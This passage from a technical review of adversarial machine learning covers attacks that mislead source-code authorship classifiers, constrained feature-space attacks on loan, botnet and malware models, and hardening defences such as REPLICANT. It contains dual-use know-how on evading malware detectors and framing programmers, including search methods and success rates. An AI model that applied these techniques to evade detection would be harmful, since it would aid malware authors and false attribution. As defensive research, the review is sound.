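Other transformations make a program read its input from a file instead of standard input, or write its answers to a file instead of standard output. The answers stay the same, which may be enough for a competition entry, but these rewrites would fail a strict definition of equivalence, which also requires the same effects on the outside world. Replacing the number type `float` with the more precise `double` can also change the rounding of a result.

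Quiring ran the original and altered programs on a test file for each challenge, and every altered program gave the same output as its original. These programs exist to turn an input file into an answer, so this tests their main purpose far better than launching an app tests the purpose of malware. The test still cannot detect the array problem unless the file contains a string that is too long. Quiring also notes that library functions with the same purpose can behave differently in rare cases, such as when memory runs out.

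### What fifteen readers noticed

Four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professional computer scientists took part in the plausibility test. Each received nine solutions to the same challenge, all by different authors. Three were unaltered examples. The participants had to sort the other six into original and altered files, knowing that three were altered.

The participants classified 60.0% of the files correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The undergraduates reached 66.7%, the graduate students 55.6% and the professionals 60.0%. In several cases, participants suspected that original files had been modified because of unused type definitions or inconsistent use of operators.

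With 15 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 48% to 72%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and 70% accuracy. The groups are too small to compare.

The test measured whether the code looked altered, which is what matters to a developer who wants to hide. Someone investigating a false accusation would also compare the file with other programs by the accused. In one of Quiring's examples, four transformations make the classifier attribute programmer I's solution to programmer P. The altered file now uses a while loop and `printf`, as P does. But it still counts the test cases upwards and prints seven decimal places, while P's own solution counts down and prints ten. A person comparing the two files might notice these differences.

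### Formatting, macros and comments

Quiring and colleagues ran the formatter clang-format on every file and expanded all macros before training. The classifiers therefore could not learn from the programmers' original layout or macro templates, and the attack could not exploit them. In a separate experiment, a classifier that used only layout features identified 27.5% of the programmers from unformatted code, but only 4.5% after formatting.

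Quiring considers the preprocessing constraint met because the attack does not change layout. But formatting and macro expansion are only two possible clean-up steps. Quiring reports that a few changes, such as adding `include` statements, are often enough to mislead Caliskan and colleagues' method. An `include` statement makes a library available to the program, whether or not the program uses it.

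A defender could delete every `include` statement that the program does not need. This is feasible, since the attack's own toolkit contains a transformation that does it. Deleting them would undo some of the simplest successful attacks, but would not affect renamed variables or rewritten loops. Quiring did not measure how many of the successful attacks would still work afterward.

The same statements may not satisfy the fifth constraint. The attack does not add words to comments, which a compiler ignores. The compiler does read an unneeded `include`, but the finished program does not use the library. Quiring's own definition of a semantic gap covers features from parts of a file that are irrelevant to its function, so a strict evaluator could count these additions as a gap.

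The thesis reports the same success rates as the 2019 paper, which predates this constraint. The claim that the attack meets the constraint is based on the list of transformations, since the thesis tests only semantics and plausibility experimentally.

### How the search chooses a sequence

The attack looks for a short sequence of transformations with Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go program AlphaGo. Each point in the tree is a version of the program, and each branch is a transformation. The search repeats four steps:

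1. **Select a version.** The search follows the tree from the current program to a version that it has not yet explored. It alternates between branches with high average scores, few visits and widely varying scores.
2. **Try several futures.** It applies random sequences of up to five transformations to this version and submits the results to the classifier.
3. **Extend the tree.** It adds the new versions as branches.
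4. **Pass the scores back.** It records each score at every earlier version on the same path.

After a fixed number of repetitions, the attack selects the transformation whose branch has the highest average score and starts a new search from the resulting program. The attack stops when it reaches a limit, when the classifier produces the desired output, or when several rounds bring no improvement.

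Looking ahead helps against the random forest, which might react to a new loop type only after the output function has changed too.

### Success rates

Quiring and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on every file that the classifiers had attributed correctly. For the targeted attack, they randomly selected 20 programmers and tried to make each one's programs pass as the work of each of the others. This gave 380 pairs of programmers, with eight challenges per pair.

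| Attack | Caliskan and colleagues' method | Abuhamad and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Targeted, with two files by the target author | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Targeted, without such files | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The untargeted attack reduced the accuracy of both methods to about 1%. Having the two files by the target author helped the attacker most against Abuhamad and colleagues' method, because without them the attacker has to guess the target's favourite names.

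Some programmers were harder to imitate than others. Attempts to imitate programmers I and P rarely succeeded against Caliskan and colleagues' method, although 68% of the other programmers could imitate I, and 79% could imitate P, in at least one challenge.

Quiring and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not query the classifier. This attacker used separate files by the same authors to train a substitute for Caliskan and colleagues' method, then attacked the substitute. Of the programs that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the original, and the overall success rate was 52%. Both models had only three training files per author, which made the authors' habits harder to learn and to imitate.

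Most untargeted attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five lines of code, and most targeted attacks affected no more than ten. But most untargeted attacks on Caliskan and colleagues' method changed about half of the features, mainly because of how the method normalises its counts. A limit on the number of changed features would have ruled out most of these attacks, even though a reader would see only a few changed lines.

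Quiring attributes the failed targeted attacks to missing transformations. Someone has to write each transformation by hand, and the existing ones cover only common coding habits. The experiments revealed no habit that is impossible to imitate, but Quiring does not rule one out.

A successful attack also does not make a programmer anonymous. It only replaces one name with another, while anonymity would require a group of developers who are all equally likely to have written the program. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) later tested whether code normalisation, style imitation and obfuscation could provide anonymity in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, and concluded that the problem remains hard and unsolved.

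### What breaking the last two constraints could have gained

Quiring gives comments as an example of a semantic gap that would make this attack easier. If a classifier also counted the words in comments, an attacker who wants more occurrences of a variable name could write the name there without renaming anything. But a defender can easily delete comments, and a comment full of unrelated names would look strange. Adding comments also cannot remove the original author's habits from the code.

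The thesis makes this argument without measuring the gain, but the success rates limit how large the gain could be. Against these two classifiers, an untargeted attack could improve by less than one percentage point. A targeted attack with two files by the target author could improve by up to 23 points against Caliskan and colleagues' method and 19 against Abuhamad and colleagues' method. The attacker might also need fewer queries or less programming work, which success rates do not measure.

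Letting the attack change the layout would not have helped it in this experiment, because the formatter would have reversed the changes. The drop from 27.5% to 4.5% shows how much a layout classifier loses when someone formats the code. That comparison involved no attack, so it does not measure how much an attack would gain from changing the layout. To measure that gain, an evaluator would have to train the classifiers on unformatted files with comments and run the attack twice, once with the two constraints and once without them.

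Quiring also describes an attack by Matyukhina and colleagues that mainly changes brackets, spaces, empty lines and comments. It preserves behaviour but fails the other three constraints in Quiring's comparison. The thesis does not run the two attacks on the same classifiers, so it cannot show how much this attack gained from ignoring those constraints.

### Newer attribution models

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, used the published code from the 2019 study on the same set of 204 programmers. They measured 90.50% accuracy for Caliskan and colleagues' method and 84.98% for Abuhamad and colleagues'. These results confirm that both classifiers work about as well as reported on unaltered code, but they do not replicate the attack.

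Choi and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models, which need no training on the candidates' programs. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, correctly classified up to about 89% of 200 pairs of programs as having the same author or different authors. In a larger test with 500 authors from the code-sharing site GitHub, the model received one program per author, in groups of up to 12. The most similar author in each group advanced to the next round, and the final choice was right in about 65% of cases.

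Choi and colleagues also report promising robustness against existing misattribution attacks, and greater robustness when the prompt includes a warning about manipulation. The tournament would make Quiring's search harder to use, because the model returns only the name of the most similar author instead of a score for every candidate. An attacker could still run the search on a substitute model, as in the 2019 study.

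*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate attribution models tended to be easier to mislead. It used GPT-4 to rewrite programs and kept 35,498 that passed three checks, including whether GPT-4 had applied the requested change correctly. DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, was both the most accurate model and the most vulnerable, while several models with 125 million parameters were more robust.

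Defenders can use similar rewrites. *RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) automatically changes coding style to make attribution more robust. Training on such variants makes the model less likely to rely on habits that an attacker can easily change.

All the success rates from 2019 come from short competition programs, and a classifier that works on these may fail on other code. *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) states this problem in its title. It also cites a survey that found that the field relies on a few benchmarks and mostly assumes the true author is among the known candidates. In a real investigation, the true author may not be among them, and the classifier then names the wrong person even if nobody has altered the file.

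## Constraints written as feature rules and their effect on measured robustness

Building and running altered files is slow. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues timed several attacks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. AIMED, which edits Windows malware and runs each variant in a sandbox, took about 45 seconds per adversarial example. A standard gradient attack on the feature vector took 0.002 seconds.

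Many studies therefore work in the feature space and write the constraints as rules on feature values. These rules form the set Ω, which ideally follows from the constraints on files.

### From rules to penalties

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) proposed a common language for writing constraints as rules on features in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. The rules can specify which features the attacker cannot change, what range and type of values a feature can take (for example, only whole numbers), and what numerical relations must hold between features.

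The loan dataset has 19 fixed features, 94 range rules and 10 relations. In the malware dataset, one relation requires the number of imported functions marked as present to be below the total number of imports.

The framework turns each rule into a penalty that is zero if the vector obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a equals b | The absolute difference between a and b |
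| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| a has one of several permitted values | The distance from a to the nearest permitted value |
| Rule 1 and rule 2 both hold | The sum of the two penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 holds | The smaller of the two penalties |

The attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

maximise ℓ(h(x + δ), y) − Σ penalty(x + δ, ω) over all rules ω in Ω, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

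Here ℓ is the classifier's loss, which rises as the classifier's scores move away from the correct label y, and ε limits the size of the change. Some penalties are difficult to optimise with a gradient, so for those the attack uses a repair step, which resets a feature to a value that obeys the rule.

### A loan application that no longer adds up

Suppose a hypothetical bank's model reads three fields of a loan application: the total credit c, the monthly payment m and the number of months n. Without interest, every genuine application satisfies c = m × n. The model computes a risk score and rejects the application if the score is above zero:

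s = 0.2 · (c / 1,000) + 0.4 · (m / 100) − 4

An applicant asks to borrow 12,000 and repay it in 24 payments of 500. The score is 2.4 + 2.0 − 4 = 0.4, so the model rejects the application.

An unconstrained attack lowers c to 9,000 and leaves the other fields alone. The score falls to −0.2 and the model accepts, but 24 payments of 500 still total 12,000, so the penalty is the difference, 3,000. A repair step that recomputes c from the other two fields restores it to 12,000. This makes the vector valid again but returns the score to 0.4, so the attack fails.

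The attack does better if it takes the repair into account while choosing its changes. If it shortens the loan to 18 months, the repair sets c to 9,000 and the model accepts the application. This application obeys the rule, but the applicant gets 3,000 less than they wanted. To exclude this outcome, an evaluator can fix c at 12,000 and let the repair recompute m. With a 40-month loan, the payment falls to 300 and the score to 2.4 + 1.2 − 4 = −0.4. The model accepts this application, which obeys the rule and gives the applicant the full amount.

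The loan data that Simonetto and colleagues used includes interest. Its rule links the instalment I to the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of payments T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

### Success rates with and without the rules

Simonetto and colleagues built two attacks on this framework. C-PGD adds the penalties and the repair step to projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and returns to the permitted distance if it has gone too far. MoEvA2 is a genetic algorithm that starts with copies of the original vector, changes and recombines them, and keeps those that do best on three goals: misclassification, a small change and zero penalty.

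The table gives results for two neural networks, one trained on loan data and one on traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. "PGD with solver" runs ordinary PGD and then uses a mathematical solver to search for a nearby vector that satisfies the rules.

| Data | Attack | Fools the model, ignoring the rules | Fools the model and obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 22.20% | 0% |
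| Loans | PGD with solver | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 22.03% | 9.85% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 99.90% | 97.48% |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | PGD with solver | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | C-PGD | 17.57% | 0% |
| Botnet traffic | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% |

MoEvA2 shows that neither model was perfectly robust, but an evaluator who ran only PGD and discarded the invalid vectors would conclude that both were. Like the first repair in the loan example, the solver failed because it restored the rules only after the attack had finished.

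Ignoring the rules can make an attack understate or overstate the risk. On loans, unconstrained PGD fooled the model in 22.20% of cases, far less often than MoEvA2 did with valid vectors. Removing rules only gives an attacker more options, so PGD's lower rate reflects a weak search. On a random forest for malware, an attack that ignored the rules fooled the model in 51.99% of cases but produced no valid vectors, while MoEvA2 found valid vectors in 39.30%.

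C-PGD failed on the botnet data, which has 360 relations between features. Each relation adds a term to the objective, and the gradients of these terms can point in opposite directions. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives every rule its own adjustable weight (a Lagrange multiplier), so an attack can enforce some rules more strictly than others. Penalties discourage violations but don't prevent them, so the finished vector needs to be checked. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), a rule passes this check only if its penalty is exactly zero.

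### A stronger attack on the same rules

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) suspected that gradient attacks had failed for technical reasons. Their new version, CAPGD, halves its step size when progress stalls, carries over part of the previous step and starts from both the original vector and a random one nearby. After every step, it recomputes each feature that a rule defines in terms of others.

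CAPGD succeeded on 6,597 original examples for which no other gradient attack found a valid adversarial vector. C-PGD succeeded on only 132 examples, and CAPGD also succeeded on all of them. The combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses the slower MoEvA2 only where CAPGD fails.

The study reports robust accuracy, the share of examples that the model still classifies correctly under attack. An invalid adversarial vector counts as correctly classified. The table shows robust accuracy for RLN, one of the study's five neural network designs, on examples of the class an attacker would want to disguise.

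| Data | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 94.4% | 92.8% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 10.8% |
| Loans | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Intensive-care patients | 77.5% | 77.3% | 61.8% | 67.7% | 60.9% |

Each row uses the same rules and model, so the differences within it come from the search. Even the 94.0% for botnet traffic depends on the search budget, so a robust accuracy means little if the budget isn't reported. It fell below 40% when Simonetto and colleagues doubled MoEvA2's budget to 200 iterations, and to zero with 1,000. Two other model designs, TabTransformer and STG, stayed robust on this dataset.

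### Rules mined from the data

Someone has to write these rules, and dataset documentation often omits them. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) derives them automatically.

Their system separates structure constraints from relation constraints. Structure constraints apply to single features and follow from how the developers defined those features. For example, a feature that records whether a web page uses a mail link must be 0 or 1. Relation constraints link features. For example, if all the links on a page are empty, none of them can lead to other websites.

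CaFA mines the relations as denial constraints, a type of rule from database research. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records x and x′. For loans, one could be:

not (L = L′ and R = R′ and T = T′ and I ≠ I′)

Two loans with the same amount, interest rate and number of payments must have the same instalment. This rule captures the dependency without using the formula for the instalment. But unlike the formula, which detects every wrong instalment, the rule detects one only if the data contains another loan with the same three values.

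The CaFA attack first mines the rules. It then runs TabPGD, a gradient attack that satisfies the structure constraints and is designed to change few features by small amounts. Finally, a solver adjusts the result to satisfy the mined relations as well, with extra steps to keep it misclassified.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measure the soundness and completeness of mined rules. Soundness is how well the rules reject impossible records, and when it is poor, impossible vectors can count as successful attacks. Completeness is how well the rules accept genuine records. When it is poor, an evaluator discards attacks that could really happen, which makes the model look safer than it is. CaFA keeps rules that a few records violate, so that one faulty record does not eliminate a useful rule.

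Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier used an algorithm by Valiant to mine rules in the form of logical formulas that every record must satisfy. Few of their adversarial vectors fooled the model, so they concluded that such rules make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same kind of rules with TabPGD and reached a success rate of 87.6%, compared with at most 60.0% before, so at least part of the apparent robustness came from the weakness of the earlier attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues also report that, for phishing pages, vectors that obeyed CaFA's rules were easier to turn into real pages than those from earlier methods.

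### What feature rules can express

Feature rules cover the five constraints unevenly.

| Constraint | What a rule can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Fixed features, ranges, changes in one direction and relations | Whether any sequence of edits produces the vector |
| Preserved semantics | A ban on changing features that the object needs | Behaviour that no feature records |
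| Plausibility | Limits on sizes, counts and distances | What a person notices in the object |
| Robustness to preprocessing | A ban on features that a known clean-up step would reset | Whether the clean-up breaks or changes the file |
| No exploitation of a semantic gap | A ban on features taken from content that the application ignores | Content that the feature mapping skips |

The importance of the right-hand column depends on the data. A loan application consists largely of its fields, so a vector that obeys all the rules is close to a real application, although the bank may still ask for proof of income, which the rules do not cover. A Windows program contains far more than its features, so a vector with consistent import counts may not correspond to any working program. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore treat the rules for botnet traffic and malware as necessary but not sufficient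 for realism.

### Extra rules as a defence

A defender can try to make attacks harder by adding more rules. Simonetto and colleagues did this in 2021 with artificial features. Each is 1 if exactly one of two chosen features is at or above its average in the training data, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who changes either chosen feature may also have to update the artificial one.

MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loan network and from 100% to 0% on the botnet network. Training on MoEvA2's own examples had a similar effect, lowering the rates to 85.20% and 0.8%.

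Part of the robustness gain measured with artificial features may come from making MoEvA2's search harder. A real system computes these features itself from whatever the attacker submits, so a real object can never have the wrong value. An attack that recomputed them after each change would obey the new rules automatically, though it would still have to fool a model that uses these features. On loans, a longer search recovered much of the attack's lost success. MoEvA2 needed 12 generations to reach an 84% success rate against the original model and about 100 against the defended ones.

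### Hardening with unrealistic examples

Defenders often harden a model by training it on adversarial examples with the correct labels. This takes many examples, so it would help if unrealistic ones, which are quick to generate, protected against realistic attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware.

For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which replaces characters, for example turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD and the realistic one was FENCE, which changes one feature and then updates all related features. For malware, the unrealistic attacks were PGD and MoEvA2, and the realistic one was AIMED.

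The table gives robust accuracy against a realistic attack. In the text rows, that attack is PWWS, which was not used to train either hardened model.

| Data | Attack to resist | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
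| Botnet traffic, Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% (PGD) | 95.24% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave partial protection for text, full protection for botnet traffic and almost none for malware. Using more of them did not help. Even four times as many DeepWordBug examples never protected as well as TextFooler examples, and raising the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

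In the malware experiment, all of MoEvA2's vectors satisfied the feature rules, while none of PGD's did. Yet training on MoEvA2's vectors left robust accuracy at 75.75%, slightly below that of the unhardened model. Although MoEvA2's changes satisfied the rules, they did not resemble the changes AIMED makes to real files.

### Why the answer differed

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing where the two kinds of attack move an example. They measure whether the changes point in the same direction, using cosine similarity, and how far each attack goes:

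aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, x_nn)

D is the distance between two vectors, x̂ is the adversarial example, and x_nn is the nearest genuine example that the model correctly places in the target class.

For botnet traffic, the changes made by PGD and FENCE had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97. Both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature, so training on PGD examples also exposed the model to the main change FENCE makes.

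For malware, the similarity to AIMED was only 0.39. MoEvA2 mainly changed byte frequencies, probably because the rules for them were easy to satisfy, while AIMED also changed hundreds of features that describe imported functions. AIMED's average aggressiveness was 42.26, compared with 0.02 for MoEvA2. These two averages may be unreliable, because the published standard deviation for MoEvA2 is 629.34, which is impossible for 1,500 non-negative scores with an average of 0.02.

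Similarity in direction does not fully explain the protection. DeepWordBug and TextFooler had a similarity of 0.89 on film reviews, about the same as PGD and FENCE on the Neris traffic, but the first pair gave only partial protection while the second gave full protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that TextFooler's examples were more widely spread, so DeepWordBug left areas uncovered. This explanation is plausible, but it was found after the fact and rests on only three use cases.

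The labels are also debatable. Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler often fails to preserve meaning, so its examples are realistic mainly in comparison with "pKorly". FENCE works on vectors, and the realism of its examples depends on its rules. The perfect scores on botnet traffic therefore show robustness only to one rule-based gradient attack. In the 2024 tests, gradient attacks failed on every botnet model, while MoEvA2 reduced one model's robust accuracy from 96.1% to zero. A different search might also succeed against the models hardened with PGD.

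PGD hardening also had mixed results in the 2024 study. On loans, it raised RLN's robust accuracy against CAA from 0.0% to 63.0%, but another design, VIME, improved only from 2.4% to 10.4%. After hardening, TabNet no longer identified any of the loans it should have rejected, even without an attack.

### Training on edits to real apps

McFadden and colleagues harden Android detectors with problem-space attacks while avoiding much of the computation. They record in advance which features change when an app receives each of the code slices extracted from benign apps in earlier attacks. REPLICANT can then search over feature vectors, where each step corresponds to an edit to an app. This replaces general rules about permitted vectors with a list of specific edits.

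REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning to learn, through rewards, which slice to add next and when to submit the app to the detector. When it received only the labels "benign" or "malicious", it evaded detection for 78.8% of the malware within 20 queries, averaged over 1,764 combinations of practice and target detectors. Choosing slices at random achieved 59.4%, so much of the success came from the slices themselves.

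To harden the detector, McFadden and colleagues gave the attack full access to it. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attack, added every evading example to the training data and retrained the detector. They did the same with a version of Pierazzi and colleagues' transplantation attack, which greedily picks the slice that helps most. The table gives average attack success against seven hardened classifiers.

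| Examples used for hardening | REPLICANT succeeds | Transplantation attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| From the transplantation attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |
| From REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |

Both attacks used the same slices, so realism alone does not explain the difference. McFadden and colleagues attribute it to variety, since the greedy attack reuses a small set of slices while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns. This explanation fits the text experiment, where TextFooler's more widely spread examples gave better protection.

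The protection lowered the average F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month of testing, from 80.4% to 74.8% with REPLICANT's examples and to 77.3% with the others. The protection also depended heavily on the list of slices. When detectors were trained with half the slices, REPLICANT succeeded in 8.7% of cases if the attacker had the same half and in 91.3% if the attacker had all of them.

Retraining on new apps can also weaken the protection. Over three years, a fixed REPLICANT attack succeeded in 0.1% of cases against hardened detectors that were never updated, and in 19.4% of cases against those that received ordinary monthly updates. Adding fresh adversarial examples to each update kept the rate at 0.6%.

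McFadden and colleagues consider the edits valid because they only add code. Scano and colleagues' tests of transplanted apps show that such edits can still be invalid, so some of the training examples may represent apps that do not run. These examples could still be useful for hardening if they lie in the same direction as working ones, but a success rate that includes them overstates the threat.

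### A distance limit in place of a test

Some malware studies use constraints even weaker than feature rules. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* lets the attacker change a vector of 2,381 features by at most ε and states that ε "is chosen to preserve malware functionality". Its defence lowers the average attack success rate from 72.3% to 34.4%.

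A limit on distance cannot guarantee this, however small the limit is, since the broken version of foo had the same word counts as the original. The features here include the frequency of each of the 256 byte values in the file, and swapping two different bytes leaves these frequencies unchanged but can make the program crash. Raising every frequency by 0.001 changes each feature only slightly, but the frequencies then add up to 1.256 instead of 1, which is impossible for any file. The study also checks the structure of the file format, but none of these checks runs the program, so they cannot confirm that it still works.

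A distance limit can also exclude attacks that work. AIMED's variants ran in a sandbox, yet Dyrmishi and colleagues measured them as much further from the original malware than the vectors from PGD or MoEvA2. Testing a defence only within a small ε may miss such files. To find out whether the defence stops them, an evaluator has to alter real malware, confirm that it still works and submit it to the defended detector.
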